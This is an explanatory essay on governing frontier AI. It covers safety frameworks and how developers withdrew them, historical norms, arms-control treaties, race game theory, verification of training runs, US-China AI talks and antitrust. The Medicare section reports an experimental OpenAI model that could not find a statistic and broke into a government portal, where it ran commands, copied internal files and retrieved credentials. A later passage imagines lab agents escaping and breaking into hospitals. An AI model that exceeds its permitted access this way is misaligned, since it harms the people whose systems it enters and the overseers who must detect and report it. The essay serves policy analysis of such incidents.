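Companies scored highest on disclosures that also help sell a product, and lowest on work that customers never see. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft, but a zero only means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. The scoring was generous in other ways. Companies that made no images or audio mostly passed by default on the questions about labelling them, and a company could earn a point for one helpful step even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because companies might have done the same without them.

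Companies made more demanding commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories, eventually twenty, agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. If they couldn't keep a risk below its threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise, but according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had still not done so by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories.

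In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI rated the twelve frameworks that did appear against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on each point from its competitors would have scored 54%, so immature science explains only part of the shortfall. Many of the commitments were also too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

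The Future of Life Institute graded eight developers in the same month. None got better than a C+ overall or better than a D for its plans to control superintelligence. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and may therefore grade harshly, but SaferAI reached a similarly low opinion by a different method.

### Promises that developers took back

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its framework and stopped treating mass persuasion as one of the catastrophic risks it tracks, saying that its usage rules could deal with the problem better. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, it would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still protect people better than the rival did.

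Google had made a larger retreat two months earlier. After the 2018 staff protest that Mittelstadt found encouraging, the company adopted principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed those exclusions in February 2025, less than seven years later. Its executives wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

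The change that matters most for existential risk came in February 2026. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. The third version of its framework dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic now says it would consider delaying if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Kaplan said publicly that a one-sided commitment made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

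That may well be true, and it was just as foreseeable in 2023. The original promise was valuable only because it would bind the company when stopping became expensive. The new version is more informative because it requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and goals for its safety work, but publishing these doesn't stop a training run.

Developers should be able to revise their frameworks. Amodei has said that Anthropic's early list of requirements included items that turned out not to matter, and some revisions add duties, as when Google added thresholds for harmful manipulation in September 2025. But in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first applied that standard to a model. The narrower standard may have been sensible, but when a company changes a requirement just before it takes effect,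 outsiders have little reason to rely on the remaining ones.

### Promises that survived their price

In the same week that it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic kept another promise at considerable cost. It refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, although it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic held to its position even though its rival OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and took the business.

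Losing a contract harmed Anthropic less than it first appeared. Admiring customers briefly made Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Anthropic remained among the leading developers. It would not have kept that position if it had paused training for a long time.

Moonshot, a Beijing company, gave up some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing the model's weights. It removed data on cyberattacks from the training material and the reinforcement learning tasks. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

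Moonshot's restraint was real but modest. The previous model had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It kept the general coding skills that most customers want. It also had a legal reason to be careful, because a week earlier the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. But the proposal was still a draft open for comment, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls such a frank account of reducing a model's abilities unusual for a product launch.

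### The Medicare breach

In 2023 OpenAI told the White House that it would share safety information with governments, but it did not say how soon. An incident in Australia later tested that promise.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model couldn't find the figure, so it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's account. The model ran commands, copied internal files and wrote files of its own, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. In the same review, OpenAI found that its models had also used three other Australian agencies' websites in questionable ways.

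Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |

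OpenAI took eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account. It accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologises for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the company is setting up a taskforce of outside experts to propose better reporting rules.

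The first account was inaccurate despite the delay. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, but the public statement 18 days later said the model had retrieved some. Early reports often contain mistakes anyway, which is a reason to send one quickly and correct it later.

OpenAI deserves some credit. After the attack on Hugging Face, it chose to search billions of old training and test runs and found the breach, which nobody in Australia had noticed. The government also took nine days to pass the news from an inbox to the prime minister's office. But the 29 days between discovery and warning could have been far too long if a similar model had been doing something more dangerous than looking for statistics. California's 15-day deadline would not have applied to this breach, because nobody was hurt.

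### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company's promise to let outsiders inspect it depends on employees who are willing to talk to the inspectors. On 12 September Altman committed OpenAI to the embedded evaluators that Amodei had called for. About three weeks later, news broke that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation.

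OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the decision with METR or the investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

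Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this. Korbak says a manager told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says senior people supported this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says she still had access to an executive's email because the IT department had not removed her access when she asked. She says that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

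Outsiders can't tell who is right. An AI company has to protect secrets such as its model weights, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish evidence about former staff. But the effect on their colleagues doesn't depend entirely on who is right. If employees don't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, the cautious ones will talk to the evaluator less, and the evaluator will learn less. The letter asks OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would be useful even if every allegation against the three were true.

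The law gives such employees limited help. California's SB 53 protects people who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers inside the company, but it doesn't clearly protect those who speak frankly with a private evaluator.

### Do ethics codes change what people do?

The employees in these disputes held strong views before anyone gave them a code of ethics. For ordinary software developers, the evidence that a code changes decisions is poor. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios. They told some participants to take into account the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest society of computing professionals. Those participants' answers did not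 differ detectably from those of a control group.

An experiment of that size could miss a small effect, and reading a code once is very different from training for years in a profession that enforces it. The participants also risked nothing by choosing the ethical answer. A code that doesn't change people's decisions when nothing is at stake seems unlikely to change them when they could lose their jobs. However, some participants may already have agreed with the code and had no reason to change their answers.

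Moral reminders have also done badly in replications. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat on a paid test. Ten years later, 19 laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 4,600 people and found no reduction in cheating.

Codes might work better if somebody enforced them, but most of the programmes in Marchant's Arizona State survey, which covers 2001 to 2019, had no public enforcement mechanism. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 30% did, and even that figure overstates enforcement because it counts committees, indicators and internal procedures as well as penalties. The survey ended before the first frontier safety framework. Today's frameworks usually say who is responsible for what, but those people nearly always work for the developer.

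### Recombinant DNA and edited embryos

Biologists have restrained themselves more successfully. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared this could create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the experiments under rules that matched precautions to estimated risk. For riskier experiments, they would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside.

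The pause lasted only months, and a biologist who obeyed it could work on something else in the meantime. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The best-known early violation came in the race to copy the insulin gene, where the reward was greatest. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved DNA, but the episode still led to questions in the Senate.

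A later norm failed more seriously. At a summit in 2015, scientists from several countries declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child was born later. He had used a forged ethics approval to conceal the work. Several American scientists knew or suspected what he was planning, and some tried to talk him out of it, but none warned the public.

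Chinese guidelines already prohibited what he did but set no criminal penalty, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. Nobody else is known to have done it, though in 2025 an American start-up raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. One known violator in more than a decade is a good record for most norms, but it would be a failure for a norm against building a system that could kill everyone.

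### When restraint holds

The cases are few and differ in many ways, so they can't prove which conditions matter. They do fit a pattern.

| Norm | Who could break it | Would others find out? | Gain from breaking it | What stood behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | A small group of specialists | Probably, when they published | A few months' lead | Colleagues' opinion |
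| No babies from edited embryos | Many skilled laboratories | Perhaps only after a birth | Fame, for one scientist | Weak guidelines, then criminal law in China |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | One company | Probably, through its contract terms | A contract worth up to $200 million | Its reputation with staff and customers |
| Anthropic's promise to pause training | One company | Often not, if the model stays inside | A place at the frontier, worth many billions | Its own framework |

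Promises of restraint are easier to keep when there are few actors, because they know one another and can agree on what counts as a breach. Only a handful of companies are close to the most dangerous AI capabilities, but that wasn't enough to save Anthropic's promise, because one determined competitor can make restraint look pointless. The number of capable developers will also grow as training methods improve and more model weights become public.

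The gain from breaking a norm matters more. Scientists who waited for the Asilomar conference lost a few months, and Moonshot lost a skill that most of its customers weren't buying. A developer that stopped training for a year might lose its investors and best researchers. An ethics code can't make that loss small, but a law requiring its competitors to stop too would make it much smaller.

Governments can do more about detection and penalties. A promise is easier to check if it names a test, a number and a date, and if an outside evaluator can see the results. The law can also make a promise harder to withdraw. California now requires developers to give notice within 30 days after loosening their frameworks. If it required notice 90 days beforehand, employees, customers and regulators could object while the old promise still applied, and a company in a hurry to launch would have to keep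 that promise for at least another three months.

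## Whether rival companies and countries can be held to a common limit

A longer notice period would make it harder for a company to drop a promise, but a competitor that never made the promise would still gain from the delay. A developer loses much less by holding back if its rivals have to hold back too, and the same is true of governments. Each then needs some assurance that the others are keeping to the limit.

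### The race as a game

Suppose two countries or two companies, A and B, each choose between racing towards superintelligence and slowing down. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 30 each | A 0, B 40 |
| **A races** | A 40, B 0 | 10 each |

A and B would both rather slow down together than race each other, since each would get 30 instead of 10. But A gets more by racing whatever B does. It gets 40 instead of 30 if B slows down, and 10 instead of nothing if B races. B faces the same choice, so they both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game between people and an AI with its own goals. Fear of being the only one to slow down is enough to make A race, even if A isn't ambitious.

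Real races have more than two players, and the risk depends partly on how close they are. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In the same model, one competitor's spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging a rival to deploy a less mature system sooner. Finke puts the American lead over China at only about seven months.

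### When cheating stops paying

If A and B sign an agreement to slow down, A can still cheat and get 40 instead of 30. It has a reason to comply if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

The gain from cheating here is 10. With a penalty of 40, inspectors have to catch a cheat more than 25% of the time to deter cheating. If the penalty is 20, they have to do so more than half the time, and if it is less than 10, even certain detection won't deter anyone.

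Part of the penalty for cheating is that the agreement ends. If B discovers the cheating early enough to start racing again, A gets 10 instead of 40. If the chance of early detection is above one in three, A does worse on average by cheating than by complying, even with no other punishment. Detecting the cheating after A has finished its superintelligence does not help B.

Other penalties are hard to find when a great power cheats. Finke assumes that a country breaking an AI treaty would suffer only minor material consequences, so the main reason to comply would be its reputation. Reputation matters most to a country that expects to keep trading, and a government that thought superintelligence would let it do without trade might not care about it. Finke mentions a stronger arrangement, in which the signatories jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop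 the machines by withholding its key. He hopes somebody will build this but doesn't assume that anyone will.

Sabotage is another possible penalty. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which each power knows that if it tried to dominate its rivals, they could attack its AI infrastructure. This might work between countries that can see what their rivals are doing. If they can't, one of them could attack an ordinary data centre by mistake.

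### If winning would also be fatal

The table assumes that the winner survives. Suppose instead that each side believes any superintelligence built in a race would kill everyone, and counts that as −100. If B slows down, A gets 30 by slowing down and −100 by racing, so A has no reason to cheat.

A doesn't have to be certain of this. If it thinks racing alone carries a probability *q* of killing everyone, then racing is worth 40(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 40 − 140*q*. That falls below 30 once *q* is more than about 7%. Amodei's lowest figure for the chance that AI destroys humanity is 10%.

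Fear of extinction doesn't end the race by itself. If A expects B to race whatever happens, and thinks B's system is as dangerous as its own, slowing down may not make A any safer. A would still prefer 10 to nothing if everyone survives. But that fear makes an agreement much easier to keep, because inspectors mainly have to reassure two parties that would both rather stop, not catch one that badly wants to win.

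The US and Chinese governments don't yet talk about the AI race as though winning it could be fatal to them. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." In the same article, Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition".

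Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. He thinks beliefs like this explain why governments later let international inspectors into their nuclear plants, which no country had agreed to before. If he is right, convincing leaders that they could lose control of AI may help a treaty as much as better monitoring equipment would.

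### What inspectors could check

Nobody can inspect a country for superintelligence directly. Inspectors would look for the things a developer needs to build it.

| What to check | What people can do now | What is only proposed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Require export licences; examine sales records | A worldwide registry of advanced chips | Smuggling, and countries that make their own chips |
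| Data centres | Study satellite images and building permits | Visits by an international inspectorate | A building doesn't reveal what its computers are doing |
| Power use | Study grid connections and cooling equipment | Meters that foreign inspectors can read | Serving customers uses power too |
| Training runs | Read the developer's own records, if it allows this | Chips that record enough for inspectors to repeat part of a run | Inspectors need access to valuable secrets |
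| Staff | Interview employees who agree to talk | A treaty right to private interviews | Employees may be afraid to answer |

Chips are the best place to start enforcing a common limit because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The United States already licenses chip exports. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. The United States uses these controls to keep its lead, but inspectors could use the resulting sales records to enforce a common limit.

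Smugglers also evade the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. A registry that covered only Nvidia and its foreign rivals would miss those Chinese chips, so inspectors would eventually need access to Chinese factories.

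A large training run is hard to hide. At typical efficiency, a run of 10^26 calculations would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month. The chips would draw roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Finke reports that the fastest planned gigawatt data centre will take 12 months to build, and even the four-month record for a frontier facility would be long enough for satellites to photograph the site.

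Photographs can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Power use gives a clue, because thousands of chips in a training run tend to start and stop together, but an operator can smooth out the swings with batteries. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct check, in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the numbers inside the model and the developer would keep a record of its training. Inspectors would pick a stretch of that record, repeat the calculations and see whether they arrived at the next snapshot. They would need the developer's code and data, the things a rival most wants to steal.

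Staff interviews need no new technology, and many people know about a large training run. But the dismissals at OpenAI may already have made some American employees wary of outside evaluators, and a Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project could go to prison.

None of these checks has to be very good by itself. If chip records, satellite images and interviews each had a 10% chance of exposing a hidden project, and each failed for unrelated reasons, there would be a 27% chance that at least one exposed it, slightly more than the 25% in the earlier example. But a competent government would try to defeat all three together, so the true figure would be lower.

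### Cheaper training and public weights

All of this is easiest today, while frontier training still needs an enormous building. If algorithms keep improving at the rate estimated earlier, about sixfold a year, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 calculations using about a thirty-sixth as many. A thousand H100s would need nearly eight years for the full run but less than three months for the smaller one. The chips would use about as much power as an ordinary factory.

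Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit every year, but they would then have to watch far more buildings. A ban on research into efficient training, like the one in MIRI's draft, would slow the process. Either way, a treaty signed now could rely on satellite monitoring and tracking chip sales for a few years while inspectors developed something better, but this might no longer be possible for a treaty signed in 2030.

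Open-weight models create a different problem, because a person who downloads a model doesn't need to train one. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

With a gap that short, a limit that bound only American companies wouldn't work for long. If they stopped and Moonshot kept publishing models, anyone with enough hardware could soon be running an equally capable one. Moonshot might slow down too, since it learns from American models, but that is too uncertain to rely on. An agreement that included Moonshot and the other Chinese developers would have a much better chance because it would also stop them from publishing anything stronger, though it couldn't recall the weights already on people's computers.

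### Nuclear safeguards

People who want an AI treaty usually begin with the example of nuclear arms control. In countries that have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count and weigh nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so they know how large a loss they must detect.

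The system has failed several times. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the inspectors were visiting. They missed it because they checked only the material Iraq had declared. The agency later gained wider access in countries that agreed to it. North Korea joined the treaty, cheated, announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb in 2006. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme partly explain why so few countries have them, and inspections probably helped.

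The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did little to restrain the countries that were ahead, since it let five of them keep their weapons. An AI treaty would have to bind the leaders first. An earlier attempt to do that with nuclear technology, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States presented it in 1946, and it would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity. One of the 43 works that Hatz reviews on nuclear history's lessons for AI concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to cement American dominance. The same work argues that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else.

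The United States and China are not in that position with AI. A treaty that kept American chip controls in place would look to Beijing much as the Baruch Plan looked to Moscow. A simple cap on training would have the opposite drawback for Washington, since China could catch up while American companies waited at the cap. Negotiators would need to trade concessions, perhaps by relaxing the chip controls as inspectors gained access to Chinese data centres.

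Hatz also collects the usual objections to the comparison:

- AI is useful for almost everything. A country can give up bombs and keep its reactors, but the chips that could train a superintelligence also run hospital software.
- AI is digital and hard to detect. Plutonium is radioactive and comes from large plants, while a thief could carry a model's weights out of a building on a few disks.
- Private companies do most of the work, so governments would be making promises on behalf of firms they don't run.
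- Experts disagree about the danger. Nobody doubted after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked.
- AI is changing quickly and unpredictably. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not fallen sixfold a year.

She replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy won't work for AI. That is fair, and the objections are a good guide to what an AI inspectorate would have to do differently. The most damaging objection is probably the change in training costs, because an inspection system could be adequate when countries signed the treaty and useless five years later.

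### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no agency to inspect whether countries comply. A country that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused country may have a veto there.

The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.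 President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The chance of detection was so low that the penalty hardly mattered. Strong moral disapproval of germ warfare didn't stop the Soviet scientists either. Some of them later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, which in the game means they thought B was already racing.

In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection system for biological weapons that countries had spent years negotiating. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and military laboratories. AI companies would make the same complaint, and they would be partly right. A biological weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine laboratory, and it may be just as hard to tell what a data centre is being used for once training is cheap.

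### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was far more successful. It required countries to phase out CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the main gases fell by about 99%.

Complying with the Montreal Protocol was cheap partly because chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, so people could keep their refrigerators. The treaty also gave poorer countries ten more years and money from a special fund to help them switch. Members stopped trading in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out expensive.

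Detection was also unusually easy, because anyone can measure these gases in the air without asking permission. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising even though countries claimed to have almost stopped making it. Scientists used measurements from Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell again.

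An AI treaty could copy the trade penalties by having members refuse to sell chips and chip-making machines, or rent computing power, to countries that haven't joined. This would hurt most countries a great deal, but it would hurt China less each year as its own chips improved.

It is harder to offer a substitute for superintelligence than for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments that want AI for medicine or office work could probably manage with specialised tools and today's models. But no substitute would satisfy a government that wants superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals, or an investor who expects it to replace most human labour. Compliance would also be harder to check. Ozone scientists could collect evidence from the air, but a training run releases no gas that would reveal it, so treaty members would have to negotiate for evidence.

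### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September 2026, France convened a Security Council meeting on AI, where Amodei and Altman asked governments for safeguards. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Amodei wanted countries to work out how to verify what models can do, set common standards for testing, and agree that AI must not build biological weapons.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company heads that they couldn't be left to prevent a disaster by themselves. He promised to put AI at the centre of the G20's discussions when Britain leads the group in 2027, and to seek a single set of global safety standards. Kratsios rejected any such global structure for the United States and offered instead to share the benefits of American technology.

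China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose its own AI. He criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony" and forcing others to take sides, and he asked governments to promote open-source models. Promoting them would make any common limit harder to enforce, because weights that anyone can download are the hardest part of AI to control. It would also suit China commercially, since its companies publish the best open-weight models.

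The UN Security Council could in theory impose binding rules on every country, but the United States and China are permanent members, and either can veto a resolution.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have made more progress with each other, though not on a limit. According to China's commerce ministry, they held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and at the end of the visit both sides announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the next round was due in November.

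Neither side explained what the channel is for. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it, or what each side would tell the other. Kratsios also set a limit on the talks, saying in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

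Such a channel could still prevent a war. Suppose an American lab's agents escape and break into Chinese hospitals. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government, and a quick message could explain what had happened. But Washington can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI took about 12 weeks to notice and report its own breach in Australia. The channel therefore depends on domestic laws that make companies report escapes quickly, and the United States mostly doesn't have such laws.

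Before the November round, Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing tests is difficult because a rival can learn from a good test of hacking ability what your models can do. Hatz describes research on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing, which found that the more complex technologies required a great deal of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

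Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If his account is accurate, the agreement goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account is vaguer. In the state news agency's report, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says the countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but the report doesn't mention a military agreement. By 28 November neither government had explained how such an agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Verification would be very difficult, since an inspector can't easily tell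 whether an officer made a decision or merely approved what a computer recommended.

Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned any limit on training more powerful models. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

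The agreements so far require almost no sacrifice from either government, which is why the two could reach them. The agreements could still be useful groundwork. If officials settle what counts as an incident and then report a few honestly, each side will have some evidence about whether the other is honest when the truth is embarrassing.

### Can companies agree to slow down?

Antitrust law is an obstacle to agreements between American companies, but not to agreements between governments. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason. Companies can face fines of $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

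Under US antitrust law, a safety motive is a poor defence for an agreement not to compete. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics code that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, holding that Congress had chosen competition and that a private group couldn't overrule that choice on the grounds that competition was unsafe. An AI company that defended an agreement with rivals to slow down by saying that racing could kill people would be making a similar argument about a much larger danger.

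Some forms of cooperation are legally riskier than others. If companies develop a common test for dangerous capabilities and let anyone use it, a court will usually weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement that nobody will release a stronger model before June looks much more like a limit on output. Amodei's plan includes both kinds of cooperation, so he asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

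*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Such an agreement would harm subscribers if they paid the same price for a product that improved more slowly.

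Anyone who brings such a claim has to show that the companies agreed on something. The Supreme Court said in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough, and executives are free to hold the same opinion about safety. But Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call on the day he made it, and a lawyer could describe that as an offer and two acceptances. Even a weak case may lead company lawyers to tell executives not to discuss the pace of development with competitors.

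An antitrust exemption would solve this problem, but rivals could then use a safety agreement to avoid competing on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the agreement as a way to share what they learned about reducing smog, and they settled without admitting anything. Instead of granting an exemption, regulators could publish guidance on which talks they consider acceptable, but that wouldn't stop a private customer from suing.

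An outside evaluator could make it easier for labs to keep a lawful agreement. It could see each lab's training plans and tell the others only whether that lab had met the common safety standard, so competitors wouldn't learn one another's secrets. Violations should also be easier to detect among American labs than among countries, since most of the labs have offices in the same city and their employees often move between them.

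The companies' safest course is to ask for a law. The Supreme Court has long protected competitors who lobby the government together, even when the law they want would reduce competition. If Congress set a limit, each company would have to obey it and would need no agreement with its rivals. The limit would also apply to Meta, whose chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown and would be unlikely to join one voluntarily.
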